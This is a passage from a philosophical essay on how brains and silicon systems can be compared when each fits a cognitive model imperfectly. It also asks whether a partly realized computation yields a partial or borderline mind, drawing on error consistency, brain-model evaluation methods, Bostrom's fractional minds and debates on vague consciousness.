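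But multiple realizability was supposed to be a fact about the world, and Polger and Shapiro object to accounts that let the choice of description decide the matter. Suppose pain is a computation that humans carry out and octopuses approximate. A vet choosing an anaesthetic and a biologist comparing nervous systems might need different degrees of fit. One could then say that octopuses feel pain, the other could deny it, and both would be right.

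The best reply follows Ross's treatment of explanation. The purpose determines which question we ask, but not the answer. An octopus's nervous system either matches H to within 5% on a given set of interventions or it doesn't, regardless of who asks or why. The vet and the biologist don't contradict each other, because their claims use different tolerances. Someone claiming multiple realization would then name H, the interventions and the tolerance, and state separately how the systems differ.

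For scientific work, this seems the most useful of the four views. Testing whether a system is near enough on Lewis's view requires the same details, and the all-or-nothing view is more helpful as advice to look for a better model than as a definition of realization. But someone who asks whether octopuses feel pain hasn't specified a tolerance, and it isn't obvious that any particular tolerance would be correct.

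## How should a brain and a silicon system be compared when each fits a cognitive model imperfectly?

Suppose a person's brain and a chip each match the same cognitive model, H, on 80% of interventions. The brain and the chip could still behave identically if they fail on the same interventions, but they would disagree on 40% of interventions if their failures never overlap.

### What two scores leave open

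Assume that H's output has two values, such as "same" and "different", and that we test both systems with interventions that correspond to the same interventions on H. Let a be the share on which the brain matches H, b the share on which the chip does, and x the share on which both fail. With only two possible outputs, two systems that both fail give the same wrong answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them fails. The brain fails alone on a share 1 − a − x, and the chip fails alone on 1 − b − x. Therefore

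agreement = 1 − (1 − a − x) − (1 − b − x) = a + b − 1 + 2x.

The shared failures, x, can't exceed the smaller of the two failure shares, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. If a + b is at least 1, the failures may not overlap at all, and agreement can fall to a + b − 1. If a + b is less than 1, the failures have to overlap by at least 1 − a − b, which is then also the lowest possible agreement. Together,

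|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

If the brain and the chip each match the model on 80% of interventions (a = b = 0.8), the fraction on which both fail, x, can be anything from 0 to 0.2. They agree with each other on a fraction 0.6 + 2x of interventions, which is 60% if they never fail together and 100% if they always do.

Two systems can match each other better than another pair does even if they fit the cognitive model H less well. If two systems each fit H on 95% of interventions but never fail on the same one, they agree with each other on 90%. If they each fit H on only 80% but fail on the same interventions and produce the same outputs when they do, they agree on all of them. This second pair may well share a computation other than H.

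If H has more than two outputs, two systems can fail on the same setting and give different answers. The adder with a faulty dial and the capped adder each give the right sum on 90 of 100 settings. Both fail on 8 + 7 and 9 + 7, but the first gives 9 and 10 while the second gives 14 both times. They agree on only 82 settings, close to the minimum of 80 for two systems that are each right on 90.

When errors are measured as distances, the triangle inequality again limits how far apart the two systems' results can be. If the brain's translated result is always within e₁ of H's prediction and the chip's is always within e₂, the two results are within e₁ + e₂ of each other. For example, suppose H predicts a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and the brain is at most 6 points off and the chip at most 4. Their ratings can differ by as much as 10 points, but only if they err in opposite directions.

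### Do the systems fail on the same cases?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a way to measure shared failures in vision tests. They count how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, still agree on 90.5% of images (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026). Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescale the observed agreement in the same way as interchange-intervention accuracy, with chance agreement as the baseline. The result, which they call error consistency, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

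Two systems that are each right 80% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of cases. Their error consistency can range from −0.25, when they never fail together, to 1, when they fail on exactly the same cases.

In one experiment, people and neural networks classified 1,280 images that gave one object the surface texture of another. Error consistency, which measures how much two classifiers make mistakes on the same images, averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard vision network. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, which its designers had called the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects. CORnet-S was highly regarded largely because it predicted the activity of neurons, but it made its mistakes on much the same images as ResNet-50, with an error consistency of 0.711 between the two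 networks.

Tests on a newer set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025), gave values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and several families of models. People also fall well short of the theoretical maximum of 1 with one another, so these values are more usefully compared with those for pairs of people who saw the same images.

We can apply the same measure to interventions by counting a system as "right" whenever it matches H. A high value is evidence, but not proof, that the two systems depart from H for a common reason. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort by different steps but always produce the same output.

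They also say that an error consistency of zero implies different strategies, which seems too strong, because a zero is evidence of different strategies only when the failures are systematic. Suppose two copies of the erratic adder, identical in design, each make random errors on a tenth of their runs. They are both right or both wrong on 82% of runs, exactly the agreement expected by chance, so their error consistency is zero.

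### Chains of near matches

If two systems share a computation whenever they agree on at least 90% of interventions, then sharing a computation isn't transitive. Suppose eleven systems, numbered 0 to 10, undergo the same ten interventions, each with a yes-or-no outcome. System 0 gives "no" on all ten, System 1 gives "yes" on only the first, System 2 gives "yes" on only the first two, and so on up to System 10, which gives "yes" on all ten. Each system agrees with the next on nine of the ten interventions, so neighbors share a computation by this standard, but Systems 0 and 10 disagree on all ten. Engineers could build such a chain by accident if they replaced parts of a chip one at a time and compared each version only with the one before.

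Comparing every system with one fixed H avoids this problem. If H is System 5, then Systems 4, 5 and 6 fit it on at least 90% of tests and the others don't. Because each system is compared with H directly, a chain of close matches can't admit a system that fits H poorly. However, Systems 4 and 6 agree with each other on only 80% of tests. For two-valued outputs, we would have to require a 95% match with H to guarantee that any two systems that pass agree on 90%. The original problem also returns if we may choose a new H for each pair. Systems 0 and 2 both fit System 1 on 90% of tests, Systems 2 and 4 both fit System 3, and so on up to System 10.

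### How much agreement is enough?

A threshold of 90% is arbitrary unless something about brains supports it. Here are four possible standards for the chip.

| Yardstick | The chip passes if | Would another person's brain pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit with H | It matches H on every permitted intervention | Almost certainly not |
| Reliability of the measurements | It matches one brain's recordings as well as the noise in them allows | Usually not |
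| Variation between individuals | It is no further from people than they are from one another | Yes, if the person is typical |
| The brain's own noise | Its results vary as one brain's results do from run to run | Usually not |

Under the first yardstick, every departure from H is a failure, and people would fail too. In the human panel of *More Accurate, Less Human*, individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%. By the bound above, the best and worst members were both right or both wrong on at most 75% of images, so no exact model of the task can fit them both.

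Neuroscientists often use the second yardstick. Recordings of the same brain under the same conditions differ, so no model can match them all. The upper limit is higher than the match between two recordings, because a model need not be noisy. For example, an erratic adder gives the same answer on two runs 82% of the time, but a perfect adder agrees with it 90% of the time. For correlations, the usual correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, use the reliabilities of the recorded units and of the map from the model to the brain. If both are 0.8, a raw correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.75.

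Even with this correction, every real difference between the chip and that particular brain counts as a failure, including differences that any other person's brain would show. Feather and colleagues note that the similarity between two brains is typically below the ceiling set by measurement noise, and that papers often report the brain-to-brain figure only in their supplements. A model can therefore seem far from matching a brain when it is already about as close as another brain would be.

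### Another brain as the standard

Feather and colleagues propose to use the variation between individuals instead. Their "NeuroAI Turing Test" works as follows.

1. Choose a measure of the distance between two sets of recordings, or two sets of behavior.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of individuals.
3. Measure the distance between the model and each individual.
4. Test statistically whether both sets of distances could come from the same distribution, and check that the model's distances aren't systematically larger.

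They report that models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals in standard tests of the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. The figure is nearly as high for mouse visual cortex, and models come close to the consistency between animals in the rodent entorhinal cortex, which helps with navigation. Models fall far short in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, and clear gaps remain for human hearing, language and physical understanding. A single verdict on the whole brain would hide these differences.

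The statistical test can be too easy to pass. With three animals, there are only three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. A rank-based test comparing three values with three others can't give a p-value below 0.05, so at the usual 5% level, the two sets of distances never count as different, however poor the model is. The result then depends entirely on the check on average distances. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that small or noisy datasets can make the test too lenient, and they recommend recording more neurons and using more stimuli.

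They also observe that a model may be closer to each brain than the brains are to one another, because it resembles an average brain. The agreement formula shows how this could happen with a cognitive model. Suppose each person matches a two-valued H on 80% of interventions and their failures are unrelated. Two people then agree on 68%, but a chip that realizes H exactly agrees with each of them on 80%. If everyone fails on the same interventions, people always agree with one another, while the chip still agrees with them on 80%. The chip agrees with a person less often than another person does only when people share more than half of their failures. In that case, H is probably the wrong model of people, and an exact realization of H should not count as human-like.

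Distances measure how much systems differ but not in what way. A chip could be as far from each person as people are from one another, but differ from all of them in a way that no two people do. Feather and colleagues suggest a stricter test for models that claim to explain individual variation, in which several copies of the model must vary among themselves as real animals do. Another check, which also works for a single chip, is whether it fails on interventions where no person does.

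### Which maps should we allow?

To compare recordings from a brain and a network, we need a map between neurons and units. If the map is too flexible, almost any network will fit, as the perfect scores for untrained language models showed. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) decide how flexible the map should be by comparing animals with each other. They look for the smallest set of functions that maps one animal's responses to another's as accurately as possible. They then test how well functions from this set map a model's responses to the brain's, and the brain's to the model's.

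One study compared several kinds of map between brains, using recordings from 31 mice that viewed 118 visual stimuli 50 times each and brain scans of people who viewed 1,000 photographs. Maps that paired neurons almost one to one were too strict to align the same brain area well, even between two mice or two people. Linear maps did better in both species. In mice, the best map approximately reversed the neurons' response curve, applied a linear map, and then applied a response curve again. In a simulated population of networks, a map with seven layers was about as accurate as the best simple one, but it made the networks' different layers harder to tell apart.

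This partly answers the dilemma Sutter and colleagues raised about how complex an alignment may be. If a certain kind of map is enough to match one mouse's brain activity to another's, a network that needs a more complex map to match a mouse differs from that mouse in a way other mice don't. But the result concerns patterns of activity, not the effects of interventions, so it can guide the choice of an alignment to H but doesn't show that H fits.

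The direction of the map also matters. Thobani and colleagues tested networks whose units lie on a sheet, with nearby units encouraged to respond alike, as they do in the cortex. These networks and ordinary ones predicted human brain activity about equally well, but when brain activity was used to predict the networks' activity, some of the sheet networks did clearly better than the ordinary ones. A network can contain everything needed to predict a brain and also much that the brain lacks, and this excess shows up only when the brain is used to predict the network. Thobani and colleagues caution that recording only a sample of neurons may affect results in this direction.

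### Precision beyond the noise

The fourth yardstick comes from Chalmers's reply to the objection that a digital simulation could diverge from a brain because the brain may use continuous quantities, and a chaotic process could turn a difference in the tenth decimal place into a different decision. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so it is implausible that mental processes depend on such precision, which would be "washed out" in practice. A simulation might not do exactly what a particular brain does on a particular occasion, but it would do something the brain might have done if its background noise had been slightly different. Chalmers thinks a defender of artificial intelligence doesn't need to claim more than this.

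Requiring the chip to do only what the brain might have done is a weak condition if we apply it to one run at a time. A perfect adder would meet it when compared with the erratic adder, because the erratic adder might have given any correct sum. But the erratic adder gets 50 sums in a row right only about once in 200 attempts, while a perfect adder does so every time. The chip should therefore produce each result about as often as the brain does, which takes many runs to check. It can pass this test even if it disagrees with the brain on many individual runs.

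Chalmers's argument also doesn't justify ignoring a constant bias smaller than the noise. Suppose the brain's reaction times vary by about 50 milliseconds from trial to trial, and the chip's vary as much but are 5 milliseconds longer on average. One trial would provide almost no evidence of the difference, but several thousand would reveal it. The difference matters if H models how quickly people answer, but not if it models only which answer they give.

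If a chip is meant to copy one particular person, the noise in that person's brain seems the right standard for how far the chip may differ from it. For a cognitive model of people in general, the variation between individuals is a better standard, because a stricter one would exclude most of the people the model describes. But that variation can hide different computations. Chalmers allows that people may differ significantly in causal organization. If half of them solve a task by one method and half by another, the average distance between two people will be large, and a chip that uses neither method might pass. We should first check whether people fall into groups and then compare the chip with each group separately.

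### Unequal access to brains and networks

All these comparisons become harder when the brain's score and the chip's score come from different tests. Geiger and colleagues point out that the only limit on experiments with artificial networks is how much computation the researcher's tools require. A researcher can set any unit to any value, as often as needed. With brains, researchers can usually do little more than present inputs and record what happens.

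This difference can be misleading. The "and" network that scored 81.25% on interchange interventions would score 100% if we could study it only on ordinary inputs, as we study most brains. A brain that scores 90% on ordinary inputs could therefore have exactly the same faults as a chip that scores 80% on interchange interventions. The bounds on mutual agreement don't apply to such scores, because those bounds require the same interventions on both systems.

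Researchers can intervene on brains to a limited extent. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment on two monkeys with electrodes in their inferior temporal cortex. The researchers simulated electrical stimulation in a network model of visual cortex and used the results to choose an electrode and a sequence of images for which stimulation should strongly affect what each monkey reported seeing. They then stimulated the real cortex. The predicted and observed shifts in behavior correlated at 0.53, so the predictions accounted for about 28% of the variation.

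This is a matched intervention on a brain and a model, which is much better evidence than a similarity between recordings. But it is far cruder than an interchange intervention, which would have to put a chosen group of neurons into the state they have when the monkey sees a different image. A current affects all the tissue near the electrode. The experiment also tested a model of neural tissue, not a cognitive model with a few variables.

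Better recordings alone won't remove the gap. According to an announcement on the forum LessWrong, *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, it is hard to determine a brain model's parameters uniquely from passive recordings, so researchers need data from causal perturbations. In the meantime, the fairest comparison is to test the chip with only the interventions that researchers can make on the brain, and to report its score on the full set separately. The brain's score will also be less certain because it rests on fewer tests. If a brain matches H on 40 of 50 interventions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If a chip also scored 80%, but on 10,000 interventions, its interval would be less than two percentage points wide.

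### Comparing two systems directly

We could also skip H and compare the two systems directly. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each of two networks, much as distributed alignment search does, then copies part of one network's internal state into the other and checks whether the second network behaves as the copied state should make it behave. It runs this test in both directions and reports the worse result.

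In one test, networks saw a series of items and had to produce the same number of responses. Every network was right more than 99.99% of the time. States transferred well between two recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from step to step. They transferred poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, apparently because the transformer recomputes the count at each step. Two common measures of correlation between internal states barely reflected this difference. Networks can therefore perform equally well and have correlated activity while counting in different ways.

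Grant also tried a version for systems that researchers can record from but not alter, such as most brains. It copies states from the recorded system into the network as before. For the other direction, it searches the recordings for a state that already has the values a swap should produce, and trains the alignment to produce a similar state. Grant tested this version on a network that the method treated as inaccessible, then made the missing swaps to check the result. It did better than the alternatives. Grant acknowledges that nobody could make that final check on a real brain without stimulating it.

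In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to establish whether two networks run the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. They use a three-step method called Congruity.

1. Find the parts of each network that make no difference to the task, and alter them to produce variants that should still run the same algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Closeness here means how well linear maps convert one set of states into the other, in both directions. Then do the same starting from the second network.
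3. Repeat this many times. If a network's own variant is closer in a share w of the comparisons, and w is at least a half, the score is 2(1 − w).

A score of 1 means a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, and a score of 0 means its own variants are always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. These scores mean that a network's own variant was closer in about 79% of comparisons between sorting algorithms and in more than 99% of those between sorting and counting. The score therefore seems to reflect how different two algorithms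 are, as well as whether they are the same.

Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits for this. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. But the scores don't have a fixed meaning across experiments. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting the next word with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the average score between two sorting algorithms for the same task.

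Leaving H unnamed still requires the same choices that naming H would require. Sun and Toneva state that their notion of equivalence depends on a level of abstraction and a class of permitted alignments. They prove that if two networks give similar outputs, and small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in internal states, then a large difference between the networks' internal states sets a minimum on how different their algorithms are. The converse guarantee, that similar states imply similar algorithms, weakens as the number of ways to implement the algorithm grows. An algorithm that both neurons and transistors could carry out has an enormous number of implementations, so the guarantee would be very weak.

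The first step is also impossible with a brain, because nobody can alter its irrelevant parts at will to produce variants. If we assume that people share the algorithm, other people's brains could serve as the variants. We would then test whether a person's brain is closer to other people's brains than to the chip. Feather and colleagues propose a similar comparison.

By comparing two systems directly, we can learn that they probably share a computation, but we can't identify that computation. If the brain and the chip each match the cognitive model H on 80% of interventions and agree with each other on nearly all of them, we still need a better model than H to describe what they share. The obvious first step towards finding one is to examine the interventions on which both systems depart from H.

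## If a mind's computation is only partly realized, is there partly a mind?

We can use a score for how well a system fits a cognitive model to learn about its mind only if we assume that having a certain mental state consists in realizing a certain computation. Some philosophers reject this assumption, including those who think that consciousness requires living neurons. Suppose, though, that it is true and that being in pain consists in realizing a particular model H. If a brain or a chip fits H on 95% of interventions, it is unclear whether it is in pain, because we usually think that a creature is either in pain or not.

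There are at least four things we could say about such a system:

- The pain is present to a degree, and a closer fit means more of it.
- The pain is either present or absent, and some exact degree of fit divides the two.
- The system is a borderline case, so there is no fact about whether it is in pain.
- The system is fully in some mental state, but one with a different content, because it realizes a slightly different computation.

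Sometimes the last answer is the natural one. Suppose H takes in the severity of an injury, from 0 (no injury) to 19, and produces a pain of the same intensity. A system that works the same way, but whose pain never goes above 18, fits H on 19 of the 20 severities. Given our assumption, it seems to be fully in pain whenever it is injured, and its worst pain is slightly milder than that of a system that fits H exactly. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee distinguishes between what makes a being feel anything at all and what it feels like to be that being. The last answer is about what an imperfect system feels, while the other three are about whether it feels anything.

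### Bostrom's fractional minds

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that an experience can be present in a fractional amount. He begins with two brains in exactly the same conscious state. He thinks there are two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, and rejects Unification, the view that there is only one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already, so Unification would imply that nobody could ever cause any pain.

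Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Most observers who measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation get the right value, about 2.7 kelvin, and only a few get 3.1 by mistake. If identical experiences counted only once, the right and wrong readings would be equally common in an infinite universe, so a reading of 2.7 would not be evidence of the true temperature.

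Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines splitting such a computer lengthwise:

1. Draw an imaginary plane down the middle of every wire and component, placed so that no current happens to cross it.
2. Put a thin sheet of insulation where the plane is.
3. Move the two halves apart.

An imaginary plane changes nothing, and the halves are already independent by the third step, so the second mind must appear when the insulation is added. Before that, no current was crossing the plane, but current would have crossed it if something had blocked one side. The insulation prevents this. The number of minds therefore depends on what would happen under interventions, as realization does in causal abstraction.

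Engineers could add the insulation gradually in two ways. If they insulate one component at a time, larger and larger fragments of the experience are completely duplicated. If they put a very thin sheet through every component and slowly thicken it, each component is only partly independent of its twin. Bostrom models the thin sheet as a device that lets signals through with a certain probability. With the thin sheet, the whole experience seems to be duplicated to a degree.

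The same problem arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time. A program with 1,000 gate operations then runs without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. If the program would produce an experience on a reliable computer, does it also produce one on an error-free run of this computer? Bostrom distinguishes three cases.

- Each gate has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables, but no device did so on this run. The computer really carried out the program.
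- Some devices did disable their gates, which gave the right outputs by luck. The computer only mimicked the program.
- The gates have no reliable core, and chance affects everything they do. Neither verdict seems right.

For the last case, Bostrom imagines a series of computers whose gates range from perfectly reliable to completely random. The computer at the reliable end has the experience and the one at the random end doesn't. We can't say that the computers in between have only some fragments of the experience, because every fragment depends on equally unreliable gates. A sudden cutoff at an exact level of reliability would be arbitrary. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience changes smoothly, so that a computer could produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

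This mind's pain would feel exactly like a whole mind's pain. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

### What would make it 0.85?

The argument doesn't determine what fraction of a mind there would be. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, take fractional subjects seriously and know of no well-developed argument against them from a naturalist perspective. But they say it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

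The degree of realization we assign to the 99% gates depends on how we measure it. If we rescale reliability so that a random gate, which is right half the time, scores 0 and a perfect gate scores 1, these gates score 0.98. Another measure is how much information a gate can pass on, which is about 0.92 of a bit. A third is the chance that the whole program runs correctly, which is 1 in 23,000. All three measures are 1 for perfect gates and zero or almost zero for random ones, but they can differ greatly in between.

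Bostrom considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer carries out the program. He replies that talking of fractional minds could then make our concept of a mind more precise. That may be useful, but it weakens the conclusion, because we would be choosing the fraction rather than discovering it.

Another objection comes from a thought experiment by Chalmers, in which silicon parts replace a person's neurons one by one while preserving the brain's functional organization. Chalmers argues that the person's experience wouldn't suddenly vanish or fade without the person noticing, so the silicon brain would probably be conscious. Bostrom replies that the quantity of experience could fade while its quality stayed the same, so the person would have nothing to notice.

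Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that if the quality of an experience stays the same until its quantity is exactly zero, a rich experience still disappears suddenly. Bostrom could answer that hardly any of it is left by then. Mogensen also observes that a quantity of experience is not a degree of truth. "Someone is in pain" is no truer when two people are in pain than when one is. So even if Bostrom is right about quantities, it doesn't follow that unreliable computers are borderline cases of having experience.

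Real neurons are unreliable too. If unreliable parts reduce the quantity of experience, an ordinary brain produces less than one full mind, and a chip that copied it with more reliable parts would have more experience than the original. We could avoid this odd result by including the noise in H, so that H predicts probabilities and the brain realizes it fully. But Bostrom's unreliable computer also fully realizes a noisy version of its program, so whether it has a fraction of a mind depends on whether H includes the noise.

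Bostrom's argument also covers only imperfect fit that comes from chance. The system whose pain stops at 18 has perfectly reliable parts, and the argument gives no reason to think that it has 95% of a pain.

Even counting whole minds can be difficult. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that chips running large language models often interweave the computations for many conversations. If each computation would produce consciousness when run alone, the interwoven ones might produce many minds or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

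### Does consciousness have borderline cases?

Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a pain or the taste of tea. Such states could come in degrees without having borderline cases. In *Vagueness and zombies*, Simon (2016) compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light. Simon allows that experiences may vary in intensity, but denies that it can ever be indeterminate whether a creature has any.

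The case for borderline consciousness starts with the physical basis of consciousness, which seems to be gradual. In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, or some systems are borderline cases. Schwitzgebel sets aside the first two and argues against a sharp line.

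If consciousness switched on suddenly, we would expect memory, attention and brain activity to change at the same moment. Evidence from sleep, anesthesia, animals and human development doesn't always show such a moment. If consciousness switched on while everything else stayed almost the same, it would hardly affect what a creature does or thinks. Perhaps only a minimal experience appears at the threshold, but even a lizard or a snail has fairly complex senses, so if it has any experience, it probably has more than that.

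Global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processes, such as memory, speech and planning. Suppose H requires the information to reach all of these processes, and some system only partly realizes H because the information reaches 85% of them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether that would be enough. The theory gives no exact minimum, so the system could easily be a borderline case.

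Many people find borderline consciousness impossible to imagine, because anything they imagine is already an experience. Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine what a borderline state is definitely like is paradoxical, because there is nothing definite that it is like to be in one.

Simon argues that for any borderline case of a word, some description would show a competent speaker why the case is borderline. For baldness, the description could include how much hair is left, while for consciousness it would presumably have to include the state of the brain or the computation. But whatever physical description we give, we can conceive of a "zombie" that fits it and has no experience, so the description doesn't show us a borderline case. Schwitzgebel answers that this shows at most a limit in our concept of consciousness, and that borderline cases may exist even if we can't describe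 them in this way.

If Simon is right and mental states consist in realizing computations, some exact degree of fit must separate conscious systems from the rest. Causal abstraction supplies one threshold that isn't arbitrary, a perfect fit, but a real brain would almost certainly fall short of it for any model simple enough for different people to share. Any lower threshold seems arbitrary. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, similarly objects to sharp lines in general, because a slight change to one particle could then decide whether something is conscious.

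Someone who thinks consciousness is sharp may therefore have to give up the assumption about computation. Antony (2006) argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of familiar theories of consciousness are false.

Mogensen has an analogy that makes it less strange for an experience to end abruptly. Imagine writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time until no sentence appears on the page. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as yellow in the last sentence as in the first. Similarly, an experience might keep its full content while the physical state that carries it degrades, until that state carries nothing. Mogensen is writing about the replacement of neurons, but the same might be true of a computation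 that a system realizes less and less reliably.

In his 2021 book, Michael Tye accepts both that consciousness must be vague if it consists in something physical and that we can't conceive of a borderline case. To reconcile these claims, he proposes that even the smallest particles have a basic, perfectly sharp kind of consciousness, which a larger system inherits only if its parts form representations that are ready to guide action and thought. Papineau's review, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this readiness is itself vague, so it would be arbitrary for some borderline systems to inherit consciousness and others not. The objection also applies to partial realization. If a chip's representations guide most but not all of its actions, the sharp consciousness of its particles doesn't determine whether the chip itself is conscious.

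Whether consciousness comes in degrees is a separate dispute. *The Negative Semantic Argument* on The Brains Blog says that it makes no sense to talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness, because there is still definitely something it is like to be only partly awake. Lee, in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but most theories imply degrees. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another.

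Even if Lee is right, how conscious a system is need not match how closely it fits a computational model. A simple animal might perfectly fit a model with a small workspace, while a human brain only roughly fits a model with a much larger one. If a larger workspace means more consciousness, the human would be more conscious despite the worse fit.

### Memory and belief are easier

Lewis's idea that a near-realization can be enough is much easier to accept for memory, belief and personality. Suppose someone remembers nine of the ten digits of a phone number, or can dial the number but can't say it aloud. We can describe exactly what this person can and can't do, and it would be odd to insist that there is a further fact about whether they really remember it. The same is true of someone who believes that a shop closes at six but sometimes turns up at half past. Schwitzgebel gives the example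 of extraversion, which nobody expects to begin at an exact level of willingness to go to parties.

In *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* for IAI, the philosopher William Lycan says that perceiving involves sense organs, inputs and information processing, and that these criteria allow many borderline cases. According to Conscious Entities' *Degrees of Consciousness* (2019), Lycan distinguishes this perceptual consciousness from awareness of one's own mental states and from phenomenal consciousness, and thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which kind we mean.

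A full account of what a system does under every intervention seems to leave little more to ask about its memory, but it still seems to leave open whether the system is phenomenally conscious. A single mental state can raise both questions. If remembering a childhood bedroom includes a vivid image of it, approximately realizing the computation may be enough for the system to have the stored information, but we may still be unsure whether it experiences the image.

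This contrast may not last. Papineau points out that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life required a vital force. Biologists have since dropped the vital force, and we now count viruses as borderline cases. Our conviction that consciousness has no borderline cases might also rest on a mistaken theory. Tye rejects the comparison because he thinks it absurd to conclude that experience never existed. Papineau replies that experience could be real even if we are wrong to associate it with something non-physical.

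### Why a 5% error doesn't leave 95% of a mind

Even if minds come in degrees, we can't determine the degree from a fit score, because the same system has several scores. The score for the system whose pain stops at 18 depends on the metric, the interventions and how detailed H is.

| How we score the system | Fit with H |
|---|---|
| Share of severities that produce exactly the right intensity | 95% |
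| Average closeness to the right intensity, as a share of the scale | 99.7% |
| Share exactly right if half the tests use the worst injury | 50% |
| Share right if H records only whether there is pain | 100% |

The system is the same in every row. If its score were the amount of pain it had, we could double its pain by testing it on milder injuries.

As with the three imperfect adders, the answer can differ between systems with the same score. If a system matches H except that an injury of severity 7 causes no pain, it too scores 95% in the first row, but we would naturally say that it is fully in pain at the other severities above zero and not in pain at all at 7. A system resembles Bostrom's unreliable computer only if its errors are random and come from chance in the mechanism itself.

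A device can also get part of its score from an output that never changes, as the AND gate stuck at 0 did. If H records only whether there is pain, and half the tests involve no injury, a device stuck on "no pain" scores 50%, but it is not half in pain.

Even after correcting for this baseline, we would have no rule for inferring the degree of mind from the degree of fit. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that even if the number of subjects rose with the size of a workspace, it might rise linearly, slowly at first and then steeply, or in some other way. A 5% error could therefore mean almost no loss of mind or a very large one.

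The borderline view has the same gap. On one theory of vagueness that Mogensen discusses, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a claim is truer the more of them make it true. Suppose the acceptable meanings of "in pain" require minimum fits spread evenly from 80% to 100%. A system with a fit of 95% then meets three-quarters of them, so "it is in pain" is true to degree 0.75. If the range is 90% to 100% instead, the degree is 0.5. We can't learn which range is right from how the system works.
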